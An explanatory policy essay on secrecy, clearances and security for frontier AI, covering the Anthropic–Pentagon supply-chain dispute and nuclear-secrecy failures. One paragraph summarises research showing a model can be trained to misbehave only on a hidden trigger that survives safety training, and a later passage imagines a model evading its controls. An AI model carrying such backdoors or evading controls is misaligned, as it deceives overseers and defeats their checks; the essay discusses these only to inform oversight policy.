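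Snowden had passed the vetting for a top-secret clearance. A private company, USIS, carried out his most recent reinvestigation in 2011. According to press reports of a government review, its investigators did not properly check his account of an earlier security problem at the CIA, and they interviewed only his mother and his girlfriend about his character. The Justice Department separately accused USIS of passing off hundreds of thousands of incomplete investigations as finished, and the company settled in 2015 for at least $30 million.

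A thorough investigation might not have stopped Snowden. He had no debts to a foreign service and no secret employer. He objected to what the NSA was doing, and his objections grew while he worked there. A background check covers a person's past, and he started copying documents in 2012, after he had passed his.

Computer controls offered a better chance of stopping Snowden. As a systems administrator at Dell, he had access to far more files than his work required, and he used automated tools to collect them. Reuters reported that the NSA's Hawaii site had not installed the latest software for detecting leaks because its network connection was too slow. After the leaks, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced that two people would have to approve sensitive actions by administrators, and that the agency would replace most of its administrators with software. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector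 general found that the agency had still not fully limited the number of users with special access. The two-person rule in the SL5 standard addresses the same weakness.

Responsibility was also divided. Booz Allen employed Snowden, USIS had done his background check and the NSA ran the network, so each could reasonably have expected another to catch the problem. Harold Martin, another Booz Allen employee working for the NSA, had been taking classified material home for about two decades when the FBI arrested him in 2016.

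Measured per person, the programme works well, with only a handful of known large leaks among about a million cleared contractors. But one employee with wide access did more damage than many thousands of careful colleagues could make up for, and the same would be true of an engineer who could copy a model's weights.

### What secrecy hid from outsiders

One of the programmes Snowden revealed collected the records of most Americans' phone calls. Three months before he went public, a senator asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper said no. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised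 the programme, and Congress ended it weeks later.

Judges on a secret court had repeatedly approved the collection, so part of the problem was that people who might have objected did not know about it. Contractors were badly placed to report it. Booz Allen depended on the agency for its income, and the presidential directive protecting intelligence whistle-blowers did not clearly cover contractors' employees. Congress strengthened protection for those employees in 2018.

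Officials also classify too much. Thomas Kean, who led the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been secret. Officials rarely face a penalty for classifying something unnecessarily, but releasing the wrong document can end their careers. A contractor has the same incentives and can also lose its contract.

Outsiders have little way to check how well companies protect the secrets they hold, because DCSA does not publish its ratings of individual facilities. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2018 that DCSA's predecessor had failed to review about 60 percent of cleared facilities in one year. An AI laboratory's customers and neighbours would therefore learn very little about its security from its clearance.

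### Enforcing security without classification

The government already enforces security on private companies whose work is not classified. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compares seven such systems, including those for nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concludes that a system needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties. Companies adopt security measures less consistently where any of these is weak.

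American experience with nuclear power, chemicals and health care supports this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock attacks on power stations at least every three years, keeps inspectors permanently on site and can shut a plant down. Government inspectors also checked chemical plants, but Congress let the legal authority for the chemical security rules expire in July 2023, and the government can no longer require high-risk plants to have a security plan. In health care, data protection rules did not prevent the 2024 attack on the payment company Change Healthcare, which exposed the records of about 190 million people. The attackers entered through a server that lacked a second login check.

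Mitch and colleagues set out four options for AI developers. The ratings below are their judgements, not measurements.

| Option | Who takes part | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
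| Industry certification | Developers that volunteer | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to work with the government | Low | Low | Low |

Only government-enforced standards would aim to stop foreign states across the whole industry. Under them, a new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect developers, carry out its own test attacks and suspend operations if necessary. It would also protect whistle-blowers and could publish the names of companies that failed to comply. None of this requires classification, which would be hard to combine with publishing names.

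Security rules can be intrusive even without classification, as the nuclear industry shows. Anyone who wants to work unescorted at a US nuclear power station must undergo a criminal records check and a psychological assessment, and supervisors must watch for worrying changes in behaviour. Plants also protect their security plans as "safeguards information", which is legally restricted but unclassified. Many of Ayres's fears about the vetting of nuclear workers therefore came true without a plutonium economy. However, workers who are denied access can see the reasons and ask for a review, and the rules are public.

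Some classified work would probably remain useful. Officials may know which hacking group is targeting a laboratory but be unable to tell anyone there who lacks a clearance. A few cleared security staff could receive such warnings and change the company's defences without explaining why. This would cost little under the existing programme and affect almost no researchers.

### AI models on classified networks

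US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a family of models for national security customers. That July the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. At Los Alamos, researchers run OpenAI's reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer for national security work, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*.

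A model suits classified work unusually well because it can run without its maker. Anthropic supplies a finished model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, and cloud companies and the Pentagon test it before anyone uses it. After that, Anthropic cannot change the model, switch it off or read officials' questions, and any new version must be tested again. The secrets stay with the government, and most Anthropic employees never handle them.

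Classified weapons networks have no link to the internet, but the nuclear laboratories also have less restricted systems, where their staff prepare data and work with outside companies. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns that a spy looking for commercial AI secrets on those systems might also find information about nuclear weapons. The government might then mistake industrial espionage for preparations against its nuclear forces and respond far more aggressively.

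The arrangement also leaves the supplier not knowing how its product is used. Anthropic's contract prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human control. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not directly see whether the Pentagon was following them. The limits were still useful because an official ordered to break them could object, and Anthropic could end the contract if it learned of a violation.

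### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The two limits were already in place when DCSA granted Anthropic its clearance, and they caused no trouble at first. The Pentagon's version of the policy was looser than the commercial one, permitting offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but not the two limits.

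Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave practical reasons as well as moral ones. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. For example, a law that lets an agency buy separate records about a person may not account for what a model could infer by combining them. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, replied that no supplier would have a veto over the military.

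Both positions are partly reasonable. A democracy should not let a company's managers decide how it fights. But few laws cover autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, so "all lawful uses" allows much that Congress has never discussed. The Pentagon could also have bought another company's model, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing private industry, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

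The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations and had become hostile in the press. On 4 March, after the designation was complete, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and said they were "very close".

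More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. The company estimated that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the Pentagon agreement was worth. Nearly all the pressure on Anthropic therefore came from the threat to its other business.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in the court responsible for it. The results so far are:

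| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision about sabotage of defence systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| What makes a supplier a risk | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Control over what the product does, whatever the motive |
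| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The court rejected the claim of retaliation |
| Effect | Blocks the 2010-law designation and the wider bans | The Pentagon can remove Claude and bar it from contractors' Pentagon work |

In California, Judge Rita Lin relied heavily on the government's conduct. Officials had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before they called it a threat, and agencies soon discussed using its new Mythos model. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic.

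The 2010 law requires the secretary to decide in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Judge Lin found the required wording in the documents but no sign that anyone had considered an alternative, even though ordinary procurement rules already allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude. Few security-state measures legally require officials to consider milder options, and here that requirement gave the judge something specific to check.

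In April, the appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would block tasks the military thought its contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according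 to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The majority has a point about the technology. Testing shows only how a model answers the questions that testers think of. In 2024 Anthropic researchers showed that a model can be trained to misbehave only when it sees a particular trigger, and that standard safety training may not remove the behaviour. So the Pentagon cannot rule out hidden behaviour in a model it did not train. But this applies equally to models from OpenAI or Google, and a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to announce its objections first. The ruling gives suppliers a reason not to disclose limits that the Pentagon would be better off knowing about.

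Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the decision, arguing that it leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has overturned three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

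### The June memorandum on ending contracts

In June the President turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. NSPM-11, the memorandum that offered laboratories help with vetting, also requires the defence and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. The White House directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies, and the order covers subcontractors too. An agency can make an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, and must report each one to the President's advisers.

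According to Fudan University, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations links the rule about suppliers' control directly to the Anthropic dispute. The rule is sensible because no army wants a weapon that its manufacturer can switch off. Anthropic says it cannot do this to Claude on the Pentagon's systems, and that account is undisputed. The clause on ending contracts is more troubling because nobody has defined a "pattern of conduct". The phrase could mean a supplier that secretly alters its software, or one that twice asks for a limit on surveillance.

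The same memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech. A company that refused to help with either would be following the President's stated policy. But in a dispute, the agency that wanted the work would be the first to decide whether it was lawful, and much of the evidence would probably be classified.

### Can a cleared supplier still refuse?

A company can refuse to sell, and the government did not dispute that Anthropic could leave. Selling with conditions is riskier because, on the appeals court's reading, restrictions built into a product can be enough to make its supplier a security risk, even if the supplier is open about them and means well. Lin's ruling protects public criticism, but the company had to spend months in court to get it, and the Washington judges did not accept that the designation before them was retaliation.

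Anthropic could afford two lawsuits because most of its customers had nothing to do with the military. A start-up that earned all its income from classified contracts would probably have accepted the new terms, and the public might never have heard about them.

The government could still use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders ahead of other customers', but the regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not normally supply. It is uncertain whether Claude without its limits is a different product or the same one on different terms, since Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the act.

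The usual model for a private firm that holds state secrets is the maker of a fighter aircraft. Lockheed Martin designs the F-35 for a known military purpose, to the Pentagon's requirements and largely with public money, and can export it only to governments that Washington approves. No ordinary customers depend on the aircraft, so much of it can be kept secret.

The developer of a general-purpose AI model, unlike a maker of military aircraft, pays for the product itself and sells it to millions of people, many of them abroad, who may care whether the company also helps to watch them. The buyer's purpose matters far more than it does with an aircraft, because the same model can summarise a budget or search through citizens' messages. The developer has also trained the model to refuse some requests. While an aircraft's failure to fire on command is a defect, many customers want a chatbot to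 refuse to help a stalker.

The Pentagon's bargaining position with AI companies is also different. It cannot easily replace the F-35, but Hegseth told Anthropic that there were many other vendors. The argument for coercing a single AI company is therefore weaker than the argument for coercing the only maker of a fighter, particularly when the Pentagon can stop buying from the AI company.

Separate government versions of a model could settle part of the conflict. Claude Gov already exists partly because the commercial model refuses some legitimate official requests, as staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025. Officials would have a stronger case for classifying the weights of a version made for the government than those of the public model, and they could limit the secrecy to that version. But a model that refuses less is also more useful to a thief, so the laboratory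 would have to guard it more closely than its public models.

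## Nuclear secrecy that hid safety failures

Classifying a model's weights would hide its faults, because only people with a clearance could examine it. American nuclear weapons plants operated under this kind of secrecy for decades. Contractors ran them, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and later the Energy Department supervised them, and outsiders knew little about what went on inside. Accidents at these plants, and a design flaw in Soviet power reactors, suggest that secrecy can make a dangerous technology less safe. But the US Navy's reactors are also secret and have a much better safety record.

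### Two fires at Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant, 16 miles from downtown Denver, made plutonium parts for nuclear bombs from 1952 to 1989. On the night of 11 September 1957, two guards smelled burning rubber and found flames coming from a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium. The plutonium had caught fire by itself. Carbon dioxide failed to put the fire out, so the plant's firefighters used water, according to a declassified government account quoted by the local blog Daily Sketch Denver (2026).

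A fire at the Rocky Flats plant spread plutonium beyond the site. Albright and O'Neill write in *The Lessons of Nuclear Secrecy at Rocky Flats* that neither the public nor the state government learned of it. The federal government had not yet confirmed that the plant handled plutonium, so announcing a leak would have revealed a military secret.

People inside the weapons programme could have learned from the fire. Eleven weeks later the AEC covered it in an internal series called "Serious Accidents", which is listed in the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments*. But Albright and O'Neill argue that the plant's managers ignored the lessons because they cared mainly about production and because secrecy protected them from criticism.

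In May 1969 oily rags contaminated with plutonium caught fire in a Rocky Flats building that held 7,641 pounds of the metal. According to the encyclopedia entry *Rocky Flats Nuclear Facility*, brave firefighting and luck stopped the fire from burning through the roof. Edward Giller, the general who ran the AEC's military work, told Congress the next year that a slightly bigger fire might have been impossible to contain. Hundreds of square miles might then have needed cleaning up.

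The official responsible for nuclear emergency planning had no plan for damage outside the plant. He told investigators that serious off-site contamination was impossible, and that if it were possible, the plant should not be there. He assumed that whoever chose the site had been right. A sceptical state health official would probably have challenged him, but the state didn't know that plutonium had already escaped in 1957.

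Colorado found out because two scientists, Edward Martell and Stewart Poet, tested soil east of the plant and found up to 400 times as much plutonium as fallout from bomb tests would explain. In February 1970 plant officials denied that the plutonium had come from the recent fire and blamed either the 1957 fire or waste drums that had leaked outdoors for years. That explanation revealed the plant's two largest releases.

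A state study in the 1990s found that releases from Rocky Flats had posed a low risk to the public. According to High Country News, the researchers estimated people's plutonium exposure and did not look for extra cases of disease. The main effect of secrecy at the plant was therefore that Denver unknowingly lived with the risk of a much worse accident.

Albright and O'Neill point out that the Energy Department later declassified information about both fires without harming national security. But by then the Cold War was over and the plant had closed, so this is weak evidence that disclosure would have been safe in 1957. A better argument against the secrecy is that the AEC could have told Colorado's health officials in confidence.

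### The reactor incidents at Savannah River

The chemical company Du Pont ran the five reactors at the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina that made plutonium and tritium for the weapons programme. Tritium is a radioactive gas that makes warheads more powerful. About five percent of it decays each year, so the government has to keep replacing it.

In August 1988 technicians tried to restart one of the Savannah River reactors, but it would not keep running. According to Time's *Big Trouble at Savannah River*, they did not realise that tritium left in the core since April was decaying into a form of helium, which absorbs neutrons and so holds back a chain reaction. The next day they tried again, ignored procedure and set off an abnormal jump in power. Peach (1988) told two congressional committees in *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River* that the attempt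 raised wider doubts about how well the Energy Department managed the plant.

At the same hearing, on 30 September, the committees released a 1985 memorandum that listed 30 earlier incidents. The incidents had affected all five reactors, and some had stayed secret for as long as 31 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Discloses Accident History at Nuclear Plant*. The Energy Department replied that it had not known about them. Within days it admitted that Du Pont had reported them to the department and earlier to the AEC, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

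Both statements may have been honest, because the reports went only to local and regional managers, according to Physics Today in November 1988. Top officials in Washington routinely heard nothing. Fort Freedom's *No "Runaway," No Cover-Up at Savannah River*, a defence of the plant, describes the events as minor and says that Du Pont had a formal reporting system from 1967. The source is partisan, but the department's admission supports its account of the reporting. If the plant reported faithfully for 20 years, the problem was that its reports went to people with little reason to act on them and never reached anyone who might have.

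Du Pont was less forthcoming about other faults. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Hid A-Plant Flaws, U.S. Indicates*, an internal company memo of 19 April 1988 discussed cracks in a pipe at another reactor months before the company told the department.

Officials also withheld information without classifying it. William Lawless, a department engineer at the plant, wrote an unclassified report criticising the plant's storage of nuclear waste. His superiors never finalised the report, so they did not have to release it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DOE and its own nuclear waste*. His former boss said that the information was old and that Du Pont had already acted on some of it. Lawless objected that outside experts never had a chance to judge his findings. Researchers at IEER (1986), an independent institute that studied the plant, also complained that secrecy,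 most of it unjustified, had limited their work.

In the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability's *Savannah River*, an investigator for the Senate committee recalled that experts from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the nuclear Navy were appalled by what they saw. He thought secrecy had spared the weapons plants outside pressure to improve, so they were "stuck living in the nuclear stone age".

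This damaged the weapons programme itself. The government shut the plant's three remaining reactors in August 1988, and Physics Today reported in 1991 that none of the usual production reactors was running. Pentagon sources had warned that a tritium shortage could compromise national security by the summer of 1989. Arms cuts after the Cold War prevented a crisis by letting the government reuse tritium from dismantled warheads. But the United States did not resume regular tritium production until 2003, when it began using a civilian power reactor.

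Workers at the weapons plants may have suffered more than the public. In 1989 the staff of a Senate committee found that officials had known more about radiation hazards than they acknowledged and had chosen not to tell workers about them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *US Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards* (1989). More than 600,000 people had worked at the plants by then. Workers who did not know about a hazard could not ask for better protection or tell a doctor about it.

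### The accident study that the AEC did not publish

Secrecy at the weapons plants at least protected some military information, but in 1965 the AEC withheld a study of accidents at civilian power stations for purely political reasons. J. Samuel Walker, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, describes the episode in *Containing the Atom*.

The study updated one from 1957, when Congress was deciding whether the government should insure nuclear power stations, because private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover for ten years. In 1964, with the act due to expire, Congressman Chet Holifield casually asked the AEC to update the Brookhaven study.

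Some AEC officials expected better results than in the 1957 study, since engineers had learned a lot about reactors. But reactors had also grown. The 1957 study considered a plant of 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, and the new one a plant of 1,000. The Brookhaven team assumed that the safety systems failed and that the containment building had a large hole. In that case, radioactivity could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania and cause $17 billion of damage. One estimate gave 45,000 deaths, but the scientists decided to leave out casualties because the figures were so uncertain.

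The AEC hoped that a low probability would offset these numbers. It hired the Planning Research Corporation, a consultancy, which examined about 1,500 reactor-years of experience (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and found no catastrophic accidents. If the true chance were one in 500 per reactor per year, the probability of such a record would be (1 − 1/500)^1500, or about 5 percent. The consultants could therefore be 95 percent confident only that the risk was no higher than one in 500. They believed it was much lower but could not show it. In a country with 100 reactors, a risk of one in 500 would mean a catastrophe every five years on average.

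An alarming study would help opponents of nuclear power, including the coal industry, but a reassuring one would suggest that the nuclear industry no longer needed government insurance. AEC officials sent drafts of the study to an industry committee, which urged them to publish no more than a few vague sentences. John Palfrey, an AEC commissioner, objected that the agency was treating the risk as "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for reactor owners to bear themselves.

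He lost the argument. In June 1965 the AEC told Congress in a two-page letter that a major accident was even less likely than before but could have greater consequences. James Ramey, another commissioner, persuaded a trade journal not to report on the study. When the campaigner David Pesonen asked for a copy, Palfrey himself replied that no new report existed or was planned. Congress extended the act for ten years.

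Walker concludes that the agency's wish to promote nuclear power compromised its regulation of the industry, but that scientists and engineers missed no vital insight. The drafts mainly confirmed that a larger reactor would do more damage if every protection failed. Walker is probably right about the engineers, but legislators needed the study to decide how much insurance was enough, and towns needed it to decide whether to accept a reactor. Neither group had seen the drafts, although the industry had.

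### The reactor flaw behind Chernobyl

In the Soviet Union, operators lacked information that could have prevented an accident. The RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, had two dangerous features:

- **Steam could raise the power.** The cooling water absorbed some neutrons, so when it boiled away the reaction could speed up and boil more water. The effect became much stronger when few control rods were in the core.
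- **The emergency shutdown could briefly do the same.** Each control rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod started to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and sped up the reaction there. Full insertion took 18 seconds.

On 30 November 1975, an accident at the first RBMK reactor, near Leningrad, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. A government commission knew this was wrong and in 1976 recommended a faster shutdown system, but nobody installed it. The people who ran other RBMK plants never learned the real causes, according to a 1991 Soviet inquiry that appears in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992).

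After the Leningrad accident, a new rule required the chief engineer's permission to run with the equivalent of fewer than 26 rods in the core, and a shutdown below 15. Staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the rule was meant to help them keep the power evenly spread, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Operators who believed this might well break the limit for a few hours, and the Chernobyl staff did so for much of the morning of 25 April 1986. They would have been much less likely to do so if they had known that the reactor could run out of control with too few rods in the core.

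Early the next morning, the operators were running a low-power test with almost all the control rods withdrawn. When they triggered the emergency shutdown, the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The IAEA's advisers think the rods' design was probably a decisive factor.

Secrecy was not the only cause. Engineers had seen the rod effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and promised restrictions but never imposed them, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. The advisers also criticised the operators for changing the test procedure on the spot, and they blamed poor communication between organisations rather than formal secrecy. One ministry, which also built the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, was responsible for the reactor's design, and another ran the Chernobyl plant. The blog post *The Soviet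 Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record* gives a harsher account, in which the state kept accidents secret even from the industry's own managers and operators. On either account, the operators at Chernobyl did not know why the limit mattered.

In August 1986, Soviet experts falsely told an international meeting that the operators were mainly to blame for the accident, and they did not mention the flaw in the rods. The IAEA's advisers found this explanation plausible, repeated it, and did not revise their view until 1992. Yet the designers had announced most of the necessary repairs within six weeks of the accident, so they must have understood the problem quickly. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced three of the plant's managers to ten years each.

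### Embarrassment as a reason for secrecy

Officials rarely admit in writing that they are hiding something because it is embarrassing, but Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC did so in a memorandum of 17 April 1947 about medical experiments on people. During and just after the Second World War, doctors working for the atomic bomb project had injected hospital patients with plutonium to see how the body handled it, mostly without telling them what it was.

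Haywood wanted no document released that mentioned such experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Documents on the subject were to be classified "secret", according to the text that the blogger Valtin (2012) transcribed. Haywood's memorandum does not mention foreign enemies. He also wrote that the AEC had prohibited further work of this kind, so the secrecy protected the agency from the consequences of past experiments.

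Declassification staff soon applied the rule to ordinary safety records too. In May 1947 H. A. Fidler, who had received the memorandum, noted that these included records of routine checks on workers who might have been exposed to radiation, and of accidents in which plutonium entered someone's body. Another colonel said that only deliberate experiments needed to be secret, according to notes published by the Department of Energy. For at least a few weeks, the staff withheld records that would have helped doctors protect workers.

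A single memorandum can't show how often this happened, and much nuclear classification had a real military purpose. But Haywood's instruction was classified under the same system and with the same stamp as a bomb design, so a reader without a clearance could not have told the two apart.

### Why the Navy's reactors were safer

The US Navy has run reactors on submarines and aircraft carriers since the 1950s. Their designs are secret, and a single organisation, Naval Reactors, develops and approves them and oversees their use. It therefore has the same conflict of interest as the old AEC. Yet in more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation, the Navy reports no accident that damaged a reactor core or released harmful amounts of radioactivity.

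Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme from 1949 to 1982, replaced outside scrutiny with unusually demanding scrutiny from inside:

- His own representatives worked at shipyards and laboratories and reported directly to him, so a contractor could not decide which problems he heard about.
- Ships reported faults to headquarters, which passed the lessons on to the rest of the fleet.
- From the 1960s, examiners who did not belong to the crew tested each ship regularly. If a crew failed, it could not run its reactor until it had put the problems right.
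- Civilian safety experts with clearances reviewed new designs, although the Navy did not have to follow their advice.

The programme also had natural advantages. Crews slept a short walk from the reactor, and officers moved between ships of similar design, which spread what they had learned. Rickover knew that one serious accident could end the programme, because foreign and American ports could refuse its ships. His successors each serve for eight years, so they live with the results of their decisions for longer than most officials.

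The evidence for this good record comes largely from the Navy's own figures, though auditors for Congress examined the programme's shore facilities in 1991 and judged its environmental and safety practices adequate. A large radioactive release in a busy harbour would also be hard to hide. But the Navy has had failures. In 1963 the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people on board, probably after a leak led its reactor to shut down and left it without power to surface. The Navy changed its restart procedures and began a strict safety programme for submarines, but kept much of the inquiry secret until a retired officer sued for it and won in 2020. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors after discovering cheating in exams at a reactor training site, and it made the case public itself.

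The naval programme is good evidence that a secret organisation can run a dangerous technology safely, but weaker evidence that others could do the same. Rickover had unusual authority for three decades, and engineers mostly understood the faults of the machines he was building.

### The repairs

Congress first dealt with the conflict of interest through the Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed on 11 October 1974 and which abolished the AEC, according to an official history by Alice Buck. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the regulation of civilian nuclear power, and another agency took over the promotion of nuclear energy. The commission did not regulate weapons plants, so the Energy Department continued to judge the safety of its own. Savannah River was operating under that arrangement when its record became public.

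In September 1988, the day before the Savannah River hearing, President Reagan signed a law that created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board's five members must be experts in nuclear safety. They and their staff can see classified information, inspect weapons plants and hold public hearings. They can't fine anyone or shut anything down, but they can send recommendations to the energy secretary, who must publicly accept or reject each one. This lets the public learn that a safety problem exists without learning weapons secrets.

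The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board depends on the Energy Department for access to facilities and information. In 2018 the department issued an order limiting that access, and Congress had to pass a law the next year to strengthen the board's rights. An oversight body with security clearances is still easy to weaken if the agency it oversees controls what it can see.

Incident reporting also improved. The Energy Department set up a system that collects reports from all its sites so that one plant can learn from another's mistakes. After Chernobyl, the companies that run power reactors founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (1989), whose members inspect one another's plants and share accounts of what went wrong. Most of these exchanges are confidential, but staff at every other reactor can read them. RBMK reactors, the type used at Chernobyl, got extra neutron absorbers,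 redesigned rods and a fast shutdown system of 24 more rods that acts within two and a half seconds.

In 1997, President Clinton issued rules for classified medical experiments on people (Federal Register, 1997). Researchers must get participants' informed consent and tell them that the project is classified. The board that approves a study must include a member from outside the government and keep permanent records.

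Also in 1997, a commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported on government secrecy in general. It described secrecy as a form of regulation that limits what citizens may know rather than how they behave, under rules they usually can't see or challenge. The commission found that too much secrecy leaves policymakers poorly informed, makes officials less accountable and weakens respect for the secrets that matter. In 1995 officials labelled about 400,000 items top secret, but only about 22,000 of those labels came from new decisions, and the rest repeated earlier ones.

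The commission wanted Congress to govern classification by statute. Officials would have to weigh the benefit of disclosure against the harm, and most secrets would expire after ten years unless someone justified keeping them. Congress never passed such a law, and presidents still set most of the rules by executive order. The nuclear cases suggest that the requirement to weigh benefit against harm would be hard to enforce, because officials are poorly placed to judge fairly whether the public would benefit from learning about their own agency's accidents.

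### When secrecy became dangerous

The table compares the cases. Its entries simplify, particularly for the Soviet reactors, where some warnings did reach the plants.

| Case | Did the people running the plant understand the danger? | Could anyone independent see the problem and force a change? | Main reason for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky Flats | Partly | No | Weapons secrecy |
| Savannah River | Partly | No | Weapons secrecy and habit |
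| AEC accident study | Broadly | No | Public support for nuclear power |
| Soviet RBMK reactors | No | No | Protecting the design, and poor communication |
| US naval reactors | Yes | Partly, through examiners and civilian reviewers | Military technology |

Secrecy was most dangerous when it kept information from the people who could have prevented the next accident, as at Chernobyl, or from anyone who could make a reluctant manager act, as at Savannah River and Rocky Flats. The risk grew when managers were under pressure to keep producing and when disclosure would have embarrassed the officials who decided what to withhold. Hiding information from the public was not enough by itself to cause an accident, since the Navy did this for decades and the operators' association still does. A conflict of interest was not enough either, since Naval Reactors has one.

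The second of these conditions is the hardest for a secret programme to avoid. Operators can receive warnings through a classified channel, but reviewers with clearances usually depend on the agency under review for access and sometimes for their careers. The compartments that RAND researchers propose for protecting AI companies' ideas would worsen the first condition, because a team that had seen a model evade its controls might not be allowed to tell another team how it did so. Classified testing of AI models, or a government-run AGI project, would need a way to warn everyone who operates a similar model, and at least one examiner outside the chain of command who could stop the work.

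## The unpublished US framework for testing frontier models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump told officials to build a secret test of how well AI models can hack into computer systems. He gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, the final say over which models are dangerous enough to review. By August the White House had finished the rules for these reviews, but it refused to publish them. There is a good case for keeping the test secret, but a much weaker one for keeping the rules secret.

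### What the President ordered

*White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reported that one draft of the order would have allowed a much longer review, giving officials up to 90 days with a new model before launch, while some companies wanted about 14. Trump put off signing it on 21 May because he thought it "gets in the way" of American companies that were leading China. According to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former official who had seen the draft said that earlier government tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies. Officials now felt ready to test models themselves.

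The final text of Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30 days. The review works in steps:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for advanced hacking ability.
2. The NSA director decides on the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials.
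3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else gets the model.
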